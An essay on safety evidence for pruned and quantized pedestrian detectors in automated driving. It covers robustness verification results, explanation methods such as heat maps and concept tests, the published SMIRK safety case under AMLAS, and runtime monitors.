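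A full HD camera image has 767 times as many pixels as one of these small pictures. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) already included the same cut-down detector, so the test hasn't become more realistic since. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of making detectors more robust, says formal verification can't yet be applied to large detection models.

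Some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to just one pixel, which leaves the tool little to track even though the classifier is very large. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor measure of what a tool can verify. The Collins network had an input about the size of a 640 × 640 colour image, and the tools found a counterexample in all six cases.

The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to compression because these classifiers store most or all of their weights as +1 or −1, the most extreme form of quantization. The best of them recognized 96.45% of German signs correctly. The tests allowed changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of the 45 cases robust, and α,β-CROWN showed that 36 were not. A heavily quantized network can evidently be accurate without being robust or easy to verify.

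Median smoothing, which *LipSSD* describes among earlier work, is another option for large detectors. It runs the detector on many randomly noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each box coordinate. It can then bound how far a small change to the image could move those medians. The method doesn't depend on the detector's inner structure, so in principle it can cover a quantized network. But the guarantee is statistical and applies to the combined output, not to a single run. At 10 ms per run, 1,000 noisy copies would take 10 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car.

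Verification tools can also be wrong. In a competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 cases involving small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers of those cases had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily have gone unnoticed. An assessor should ask for the same result from two independent tools, or for a proof that a simple separate program can check. The organizers hope eventually to require checkable proofs from every competitor.

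Arithmetic was also a problem in the competition. The organizers evaluated every counterexample with one fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, and they warn that borderline cases could turn out differently in another implementation. That warning also applies to the compiled program in a car, because it is a different implementation.

### How far such a proof reaches

A robustness proof doesn't show that the network's original answer was right, so a developer has to count only images the network classifies correctly, as in the CIFAR-10 figures of 60.28% and 34.60%.

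The permitted changes are also tiny compared with those that occur on a road. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes might have a brightness level of 40 and the wall behind them a level of 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels along their outline change by 160 levels, while a typical proof allows 2 or 8. The proof doesn't cover the new image, even though a human would hardly see a difference.

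When a certified distance adds up changes over the whole image, an assessor needs the image size to interpret it. A distance of 0.3, as in Murray's digit classifier, lets all 784 pixels change by about 2.7 brightness levels at once. In a full HD colour image, the same distance allows an even change of only 0.03 levels, which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit camera can record.

Researchers can replace arbitrary pixel changes with realistic ones, but the ranges of these changes are often still very small. The MetaRoom cases cover, for example, camera rotations of 0.00025 degrees or movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a millionth of a second.

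In the cGAN problems, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The tool tries to prove that the estimate is close enough for every combination of the five numbers within stated ranges. Such a proof can cover visible changes in the scene that a limit of 2 brightness levels per pixel would exclude. But the images are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the tools refuted this claim in 12 of the 21 cases.

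Even a successful proof of this sort covers only images the generator can produce. A generator trained without images of people under umbrellas or on crutches may be unable to produce them, in which case the proof would not show whether the detector finds such people. To support a claim that it does, a developer needs to test the deployed network on images of them.

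## Explanations of a network's decisions as safety evidence

Tests measure how often a network is right, and a robustness proof shows that its output stays the same under small changes to a particular image. Neither shows which parts of an image the output depends on. A detector might find every pedestrian in a test set partly because of the zebra crossings under their feet, and then miss people who cross elsewhere. Explanation methods are meant to expose such dependencies.

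In "Explainability First!", an article in a seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, eds., 2019), Markus Borg argues that safety assessors need explanations before anything else. Before anyone can certify systems that rely on neural networks, he writes, "we first need to find ways to explain why they are safe". Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer links every safety requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Borg asks what happens when such a link ends in a neural network, whose millions of weights nobody can review like source code. The link could lead to the program that calls the network, to its architecture, to its weights or to particular training images, and he suspects that assessors may need several of these.

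Compression adds to Borg's problem, because pruning deletes some of the weights at the end of the link and quantization changes the rest. Explaining why a system is safe also takes much more than explaining one output. Another chapter of the same report defines an explanation as something that makes a typical member of a stated group understand the matter in question. A picture that helps a developer find a bug may explain very little to an assessor who has to decide whether a car will brake for pedestrians.

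### Heat maps

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced one output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so many researchers use Grad-CAM, which works with the channels of a late layer:

M = ReLU(Σ U_c × A_c)

Here A_c is the activation map of channel c, U_c is the average gradient of the output score with respect to that channel, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose one channel responds to legs, with activations of 0, 3 and 1 at the left, middle and right of an image, and another responds to leaves, with activations of 2, 0 and 1. If the "pedestrian" score has an average gradient of 0.5 for legs and −0.4 for leaves, the weighted sums are −0.8, 1.5 and 0.1. ReLU changes the −0.8 to 0, so the heat map highlights the middle.

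LIME, another common method, needs only the network's outputs. It makes many altered copies of an image, typically by hiding different patches, and records how the output changes. It then fits a linear model to the results, whose coefficients give the importance of each patch.

### Convincing maps from random networks

A heat map can look right for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a method that passes only positive gradients back through the network, still produced clear outlines of the object after the classifier no longer worked. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, an untrained filter that marks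 sharp changes in brightness.

Integrated gradients, a popular way to reduce noise, has a related weakness. The method multiplies the difference between each pixel and a baseline, often a black image, by the average gradient along the path between them. With a black baseline, a bright traffic sign against a dark background can therefore produce a sign-shaped map even if the gradients are random. A completely black pixel always scores zero, so a pedestrian's black coat would be missing from the map even if the detector relied on it.

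If an explanation method's heat maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized, they can't show that pruning or quantization has preserved how the network makes its decisions. An assessor who receives heat maps should ask for the results of this randomization test on the same network. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading.

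### Testing for concepts

A concept test checks whether a network's internal features correspond to something a person would recognize, such as a head or a leg. One common version trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations at each position p:

s(p) = σ(Σ w_c × A_c(p) + b)

People first mark the heads in sample images. Training then adjusts w and b, while the network's weights stay fixed, until s(p) is close to 1 on heads and close to 0 elsewhere. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Developers then measure how well the probe finds heads in new images.

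*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of slides from the car supplier Continental, uses such a test to look for violations of the rule that wherever there is a head, there must be a person. If the probe gives a position a head score of 0.9 but the network's "person" score there is 0.1, the network may have missed a pedestrian. This check needs no labels on the new images, so a developer can run it on large amounts of recorded driving. It will miss people whose heads are not represented in the network's features.

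A successful probe shows that information about heads is present, but the network's output may not depend on it. To test this, developers can shift the activations slightly along the weights w and see whether the "person" score rises. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) avoids part of the problem by building concepts into the detector. Training groups the detector's internal features by body part, and each detected part can be compared with a stored example of the concept. A manufacturer that compressed such a detector would have to check that the groups were still separate.

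### Hidden legs and an inadequate test set

The clearest use of an explanation in a driving safety argument is one that weakened the argument. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined why a test result should give anyone confidence in a network's performance. Slightly simplified, they write the step from test to claim as

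E(s) > target ⇒ P(the network meets its guarantee) > required probability

where E(s) is the result on a test sample s, and P covers every input that meets the stated assumptions. The step is valid only if the sample can reveal the faults that matter.

Researchers from Bosch and the University of York used the example of a requirement to detect partly hidden pedestrians, such as people behind street furniture or pushchairs. The usual evidence is a test set that contains both partly hidden and fully visible people. The researchers trained SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, on street images from the CityPersons dataset and looked for channels that respond to the lower half of the body. They counted a channel as active if its average value in that region was higher than its average over the whole image. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in a test set of 383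 images from Munich. Ten channels that had been active in 80 to 85% of cases were active in 5 to 25% after masking.

Burton and colleagues used this result against the claim that the test data were sufficient. A count of missed people doesn't show which body parts were hidden. Suppose a test set has 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians, of whom 100 have hidden legs. If the detector misses 40% of those 100 and 5% of the other 900, it misses 85 people, or 8.5%. It would pass a limit of 10% despite its serious weakness in detecting people with hidden legs.

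The experiment doesn't show that the detector has this weakness. It reports activations but no miss rates, and the researchers chose the channels because they respond to legs, so a drop is expected when the legs disappear. Other channels may respond to heads and shoulders well enough to find the person. The result is still a good reason to collect more images of people with hidden legs and count the misses. If the network is later pruned, the developer has to repeat the analysis, because pruning could remove the channels for heads and make the detector more dependent on legs.

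### Heat maps before and after pruning

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, compressed VGG16, an older image classifier, in three ways and compared the Grad-CAM maps for everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. The last column shows how often the hottest point of the map lay on the labelled object, among images the network classified correctly. The mAP here scores whole-image labels, not bounding boxes.

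| Network | mAP | Hottest point on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 15.2 million weights | 91.83 | 80.21% |
| Distilled, 0.29 million weights | 76.91 | 67.26% |
| Distilled, trained to match the original's maps | 80.86 | 79.12% |
| Filters pruned | 83.76 | 75.29% |
| Filters pruned, trained to match | 89.07 | 81.08% |
| Single weights pruned | 87.42 | 75.43% |
| Single weights pruned, trained to match | 89.96 | 79.25% |

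All three kinds of compression moved some of the hottest points in the heatmaps off the object, even when the prediction was correct. Park and colleagues say this can happen even when a compressed network performs as well as the original, but their experiment doesn't show that, because their compressed networks lost between 4 and 15 points of mAP.

Their remedy adds a term to the training error that penalizes differences between the maps of the original and compressed networks. For the distilled network, this almost restored the maps but left the mAP 11 points below the original's, so a network can have good maps and still be much less accurate. The maps are also no longer an independent check on a network that was trained to produce good ones. Park and colleagues warn that their method could create a false sense of security.

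Other studies disagree about whether pruning harms explanations, partly because they prune by very different amounts. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that integrated-gradients maps became sharper with up to 30% pruning and noisier at 50 to 70%. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) summarizes earlier work with a similar pattern, including a study in which the relevant pixels moved from the object to the background as pruning increased. But *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning* (Tan, 2024) found that removing only the least important neurons badly corrupted the explanations without noticeably changing the predictions.

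In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) make the most favourable claim for driving. They removed 10 to 20% of the weights from traffic-sign classifiers and concluded that pruning makes heat maps clearer and more faithful. Their measure of how concentrated the maps are doesn't support the claim that they become clearer. It changed by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they pruned after training.

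To measure faithfulness, Suwal and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and recorded the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned networks, which they took as a sign of better maps. But accuracy could also fall faster because the pruned networks are more sensitive to missing pixels, even if their maps are no better. Removing random pixels from the images given to both pruned and unpruned networks would help distinguish between these two causes.

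Maps can also fail because the gradients used to compute them collapse. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) removed 95% of the weights from medical image classifiers. The Grad-CAM maps stayed largely consistent with one pruning method, SNIP, but other heavily pruned networks gave useless maps because of gradient collapse. In the example with legs and leaves, gradients near zero would leave the map almost blank even if the leg channel still responded normally. A bad map is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the network uses the wrong part of the image.

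Concept tests have been more reassuring. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from the classifier ResNet-50 and examined how well its internal units matched human concepts. The match worsened only when accuracy fell, after more than 83% of the weights had been removed. This overall result could still hide the loss of one concept that matters for safety, such as "wheelchair".

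### Heat maps before and after quantization

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, converted the weights of five classifiers to 8 and 4 bits. The classifiers distinguished pizza from steak, or a bike from a bicycle in photographs from Bangladesh. The table compares the explanation maps of the 8-bit networks with those of the full-precision networks. Overlap is the number of pixels in the top 20% of both maps, divided by the number in the top 20% of at least one.

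| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 0.963 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.641 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.571 | 0.384 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.143 |

Two unrelated maps would share 4% of the image and together cover 36%, an overlap of 0.11. The LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 overlap only slightly more than that. The two networks designed for small devices have the worst results. Some of the difference may come from LIME itself, since its samples are random and the study doesn't report how much two runs on the same network differ.

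Rabbi and colleagues also hid or revealed the pixels that each heat map ranked highest and measured the effect on the network's confidence. By this test, the quantized networks' maps were about as faithful as the originals'. Both maps can be faithful even if they differ, because a photograph usually contains more evidence than a network needs, and two networks can reach the same answer from different parts of it. A manufacturer therefore can't use the original network's heat maps to explain the deployed network.

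When 8-bit conversion turned a right answer into a wrong one, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after conversion were negatively correlated on average. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that such errors usually come with a shift to different visual evidence. But the negative correlation could partly result from having only two classes, pizza and steak. If each map explains its own network's prediction, one shows the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak, and these would differ even if nothing else had changed.

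Explanations can stay almost unchanged when a network is converted to INT8, if it has had quantization-aware training. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared 3,600 pairs of explanation maps from before and after conversion to real INT8 arithmetic, and the top 10% of image patches overlapped by 97% on average. The network had already gone through quantization-aware training before the comparison, so the result covers only the last step from simulated to real integers.

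That last step matters especially for gradient maps, because the zero gradients that defeat attacks on integer networks also make these maps useless. Rabbi and colleagues avoided this problem by quantizing only the weights. If the activations are integers too, a developer has to compute Grad-CAM on a floating-point simulation, which may not behave exactly like the deployed program. LIME and simple masking tests can run on the deployed program because they need only its outputs.

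### From an explanation to a safety claim

An explanation is most useful when it reveals that a network relies on a wrong cue. If heat maps suggest that a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, the developer can edit the crossings out of the test images and count how many more pedestrians the detector misses. A large increase confirms the dependence, whether or not the heat maps accurately reflected how the detector works.

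Developers can then try to stop the network from relying on the cue. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a method that runs a network on images without the cue and weakens the neurons that stay inactive. If those images also contain no wheelchairs, the method could weaken the neurons that respond to wheelchairs, so the repaired network needs new tests on rare cases.

Heat maps cannot put a limit on how often a network fails, no matter how many there are. If a detector finds all of 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians, its miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If a manufacturer instead presents heat maps for 3,000 detections, each centred on the pedestrian, the sample includes only people the detector found, and the maps would look just as good if it had missed another 3,000.

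## A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

A manufacturer must combine tests, proofs and explanations in a safety case, but outsiders rarely see a complete one. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, a demonstration emergency-braking system built by Swedish companies and research institutes. They believe it is the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

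### How SMIRK decides to brake

The developers kept the ODD as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, and that pedestrian stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

A radar detects objects ahead and estimates the time to a collision. If that time is less than 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small detector with about 7.5 million weights. The trained model takes up about 14 MB, or nearly 2 bytes per weight, which suggests the file stores 16-bit numbers. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a runtime monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes both checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

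The main part of the monitor is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers (1,024 here) and tries to reconstruct the image from them. SMIRK cuts out the contents of the detector's box, stretches them to a standard shape and feeds them to the autoencoder. It then calculates the mean squared error

E = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of the n original pixel values and x′ᵢ is its reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on pedestrians should reconstruct a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. If E exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit corresponds to a typical error of √0.004 ≈ 0.063, or 16 brightness levels out of 255.

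Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, regardless of later images. The developers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

### Requirements and results

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. According to the hazard analysis, it could violate this requirement in two ways, both potentially fatal. It could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which the driver has no chance to counteract.

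The developers derived numerical targets from these hazards. The table compares four of the targets with the detector's results on the verification images, which were not used to develop it.

| Requirement | Target | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
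| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process at least 10 images a second. The largest position error was 12.8 cm. In the simulator, the longest processing time for an image was 51.6 ms, about half the 100 ms allowed.

The detector produces too many false positives without the monitor, and SMIRK with the monitor fails the requirement for sequences as written. Borg and colleagues count that requirement as met because their results tables use a limit of 3%, while the limit in the requirement is 1%. An assessor would need to find out which limit is wrong and why nobody caught the error.

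The 93% target comes from a worked example in the guidance that the project followed. The developers checked that SMIRK could reach it, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

That guidance is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It has six stages and calls for 34 items, including requirements, datasets, test results and arguments.

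In stage 1, developers define the scope by describing the whole system, its ODD and the network's role, and by deciding which system-level safety requirements the network must help meet. In stage 2, they turn these into testable requirements, such as the 7% limit on misses, and must show that the new requirements reflect the system-level ones. For SMIRK, reviewers from the partner organizations inspected the requirements individually and then discussed them in a meeting.

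Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, SMIRK's images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, and no labelled box may be more than 10% larger than necessary. Developers divide the data into separate sets for development, internal tests and verification. SMIRK's simulator has eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three adults and used two others for internal tests. They reserved a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker for verification.

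In stage 4, developers train the network, test it internally and record their decisions. For SMIRK, one decision was to ignore detections with a confidence below 0.448, a threshold chosen to limit false positives. In stage 5, people who didn't develop the network verify it. Engineers from Infotiv, one of the companies in the project, did this for SMIRK with 208,884 images. Every pedestrian in those images is one of three figures, which limits what can be concluded from them. More images of the boy among the three, for example, would add little evidence about other children.

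In stage 6, developers test the network inside the complete system. The tests for SMIRK include 25 basic scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurs at least once. SMIRK started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. If it had braked at 8 m/s² from the start, it would have slowed to about 3 m/s before the impact. The results show no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, so the warning probably came too late. The scenario still counts as a success, because the test only requires SMIRK to start braking.

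### From the top claim to the test images

The part of the argument that deals with missed pedestrians runs as follows:

1. SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. For this, the recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports less than 4 seconds to a collision.
3. For this, it must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
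4. On the verification images, it missed 2,927 out of 92,592, or 3.2%.

The result in line 4 supports line 3 only if the images represent the ODD, the testers were independent and the test computer behaves like the one in the car. Under AMLAS, each of these conditions needs a separate claim. The step from line 3 to line 2 is weaker, since a component that misses 7% of pedestrians does not identify them "in all valid scenarios". The miss rate, like mAP, also doesn't show whether the detector keeps missing the same person. The requirement for sequences is meant to rule out such repeated misses, and SMIRK with its monitor does not meet that requirement as written.

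The results for each figure show who is affected. Each row of the table covers about 67,600 images, at all distances.

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most misses of the boy occurred more than 80 m away, beyond the range of the requirements. The road worker is the more serious problem because he accounts for 92% of the misses that the monitor added, and all the added misses were within 50 m, where the car most needs to brake. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 70 km/h needs 24 m to stop. The three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed the road worker's clothes badly.

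These are counts of images, so they don't show in how many encounters SMIRK would fail to brake. SMIRK braked in all four basic scenarios with the road worker, but a single rejection makes it ignore a person for the rest of the encounter. The published summary of known errors mentions partly visible people, distant children and the monitor's weakness at close range, but not the road worker.

SMIRK can defensibly do nothing when the monitor rejects an object, because a driver is at the wheel. A driverless car with the same design would keep driving towards people whom the monitor rejected as unfamiliar.

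### If the detector is compressed afterwards

Safety cases traditionally assume that the product does not change after an assessor approves it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that model updates undermine this assumption, and so does compression. Nobody has published a compressed SMIRK with a revised safety case, so the following analysis is inferred from SMIRK's design and from results for other compressed detectors.

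| Evidence | Status after pruning or quantization | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| ODD and hazard analysis | Still valid | Confirm that sensors and function are unchanged |
| Numerical requirements | Valid but incomplete | Limit new errors, and apply the limits to each type of pedestrian |
| Data requirements and images | Mostly valid | Use only development images for retraining and range calibration |
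| Development record | Incomplete | Add the pruning, retraining, calibration and compiler settings |
| Confidence threshold of 0.448 | Unreliable | Choose it again |
| Internal and independent test results | Valid only for the original network | Repeat them all with the deployed network |
| Monitor threshold of 0.004 | Unreliable | Choose it again and repeat the tests by figure |
| System tests and timing | Valid only for the original network | Repeat them on the vehicle's chip |

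The existing limit of 7% allows 6,481 misses within 50 m, and SMIRK with its monitor has 2,927, so a compressed detector could add 3,554 misses and still pass. If all of these were images of the boy, the miss rate for him within 50 m would rise from 0.9% to 13%. Borg and colleagues checked the boy's images separately against the limits, but the requirement doesn't include this check. Pruning has made other driving detectors lose far more accuracy on some road users than on others, so a developer should make the check compulsory.

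Engineers can reuse the verification images only if they don't use them to choose the compressed network. If they try ten versions and keep the one that scores best on these images, the images become development data and the result is no longer independent. A new verification set would need new pedestrians, but SMIRK has already used all eight figures in the simulator.

Quantization could also push the confidence of some correct detections below the 0.448 threshold. Lowering the threshold could restore them but could also let more false positives through.

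The monitor may need a new threshold even if nobody changes the autoencoder, because the autoencoder's input depends on the detector's box. Suppose the original detector draws a box 40 pixels wide around a pedestrian, and the quantized one draws a box 46 pixels wide. The cut-out contains more background, and the person appears 13% narrower after stretching. If this raises the reconstruction error from 0.0035 to 0.0041, SMIRK will stop responding to that pedestrian.

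Quantizing the autoencoder as well would add more error. A random error of 0.03 per pixel would raise the mean squared error by 0.03² = 0.0009, enough to raise a pedestrian's error from 0.0035 to 0.0044. With a higher threshold, the monitor would accept that pedestrian, but it might also accept cones and other objects that it used to reject. The developer would have to measure both effects again.

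The monitor can't compensate for pedestrians whom the compressed detector newly misses, because it only checks objects that the detector has already reported.

After quantization without retraining, the developer can run the original and quantized networks on the same images and examine every new error. This comparison is also useful after pruning and retraining, but the developer then also has to repeat stages 4 to 6 of AMLAS as if for a new network.

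### Concerns beyond the simulator

KI Absicherung, a German research project, also used pedestrian detection as its example. The survey by Houben and colleagues and the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues came out of it. The project linked each method for testing or improving a network to the evidence that the method could provide for a safety argument. Such links are useful for compression because the developer has to state what a method is supposed to show. For example, a pruning method designed for robustness would need test results for the pruned network in bad weather.

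Another way to look for gaps is to start from how neural networks fail. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes fourteen "safety concerns", refined from an earlier list of nine. It defines a safety concern as the source of a weakness in a network. For example, if the training data lack a certain kind of stop sign, the network may fail to recognize one on the road, and the car may then fail to stop.

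Abrecht and colleagues, all from Bosch, group the concerns by origin: the open world, the data, the network, and its analysis and evaluation. SMIRK avoids most of the open-world concerns because its simulator contains only what a script puts there. On real roads, new things appear after engineers have collected their data. The researchers give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. A tracker that then expects the riders to move at walking speed could badly misjudge where they will be.

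Abrecht and colleagues also point out that ordinary training weights every example equally, whereas safety engineers weight how often a situation occurs by how severe the harm could be.

### Whether good results imply safety

SMIRK counts a detection as correct if the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, object that a good score on this measure does not imply safety. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box that covers only the left 32 pixels scores 0.8, but a car that treats everything outside the box as free road could hit the part of the person outside it. A box of 100 × 120 pixels around the whole person scores 4,000/12,000 = 0.33, but a car that stays out of it can't hit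 the pedestrian.

SMIRK's tests contain similar cases. In two of its published examples of "false positives", the detector found a pedestrian and braking would have been right, but the boxes scored only 0.3 and 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues make the same kind of objection to mAP and to measures of test coverage, such as the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. A test set could activate every neuron without showing that the network finds pedestrians.

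The safety case proposes a measure tied directly to the safety goal that the predicted box must contain the whole pedestrian. To meet this goal, every predicted box is enlarged by the largest factors needed on the training data, which in the example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. The argument, written in formal logic, has the premises that the network behaves on the road as it does on the training data and that the enlarged boxes cover all labelled boxes in that data. The conclusion is that the enlarged boxes cover all pedestrians on the road.

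The conclusion doesn't follow, because a labelled box might not cover the whole person. The proof also needs the premise that each labelled box does cover the whole person, and the geometric rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Some methods calculate the confidence in a conclusion from the confidence in each premise. With 100% confidence in both original premises, such a method could give 100% confidence in a conclusion that doesn't follow. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that the calculated confidence is at best an upper limit.

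The point about logic is sound, but the proof assumes that the network behaves on every road as it does on the training data, which no developer can establish. Both original premises are also about a particular network, so if quantization shifts the boxes, the factors 1.9 and 1.2 may no longer be large enough.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, offers another way to deal with such gaps. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers using the method look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence. They must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also add side claims that justify individual steps of the argument. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement.

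A reviewer using this method could raise the defeater that the labels may not cover the whole pedestrian. The developer could answer by measuring a sample of labels and adding a side claim. For SMIRK, an obvious defeater is that the monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothes, and the results for the road worker support this concern.

Assurance 2.0 does not remove the logical problem, since nobody can be sure of having found every defeater. But formal logic can't supply evidence about real roads. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) adopts a combination suggested by Rushby, in which the steps within the argument are strict deductions and only the lowest claims, which rest directly on evidence, generalize from tests. This is the most convincing answer to the objection because it leaves uncertainty only in claims that a developer can test.

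Salay and colleagues apply the idea to the problem of relating a detector's score to a car's crash rate. An earlier template for safety cases includes sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

Salay and colleagues connect such numbers by identifying patterns of errors that cause a crash in a given situation, such as repeatedly missing an oncoming car while waiting to turn left. They set a limit on how often the situation and the pattern occur together. Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian in its path once in 1,000 hours, and the detector produces a fatal pattern of misses in one of 10,000 such encounters. These misses would cause one fatal crash in 10 million hours. If quantization doubled the frequency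 of the pattern, the rate would rise to one in 5 million hours.

This structure would save work after compression. How often pedestrians step into the road does not depend on the network, so the developer only has to measure the error patterns again. If compression changes the processing time, the developer must also check which patterns are dangerous, because a faster network leaves more time to recover from a miss.

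### A monitor that checks rules

SMIRK's monitor checks for unfamiliar images. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) introduces FAME, which instead checks whether the detector's output obeys a written rule over time. In the paper's experiment, the detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. A program translated this rule into a small monitor, which used less than 0.1% of the detector's processing time. If the detector breaks the rule, the car can slow down, switch to a backup or stop.

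Yang and Wang tested FAME with the detector YOLOv4 in 200 simulated drives. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary drives. In the other 100, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In the two it missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule didn't cover.

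A high detection rate was almost guaranteed, because Yang and Wang counted a drive as a failure if the detector broke the rule, and the monitor checks the same rule. The rate therefore doesn't show how many dangerous errors the monitor would catch if the rule were incomplete. It is also imprecise, since there were only 31 failures and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%.

The evidence on false alarms is limited too. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate in ordinary drives could be as high as 3.6%, or one in 28. They would need about 30,000 drives without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. They report no false-alarm rate for the difficult drives, where false alarms are more likely.

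FAME can detect when a pedestrian disappears from the detector's output. In one drive, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 images, and FAME raised an alarm because it had been tracking that person. If the detector had never found the pedestrian, FAME would have had no track and couldn't have raised that alarm. A monitor that uses only the detector's output therefore can't be the sole protection against new misses.

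For a compressed detector, the rule can stay the same if it expresses a real safety need, but the developer has to check the confidence limit. If quantization lowers typical scores from 0.82 to 0.79, the monitor will raise alarms for pedestrians the detector still finds. The developer could run the original and deployed networks on the same drives to count the new alarms and see how many involve pedestrians the deployed network no longer detects.

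## What road and aviation standards ask when a model is changed after training

SMIRK's design determines which tests its developers would have to repeat after compression, but an assessor will usually also check a safety argument against published standards. Ideally, these would specify how to examine a pruned or converted network and how much accuracy it may lose. The road standards cover such changes only briefly. European aviation guidance is more explicit but doesn't yet extend to the most critical functions, and no public text in either industry sets a numerical limit on accuracy loss.

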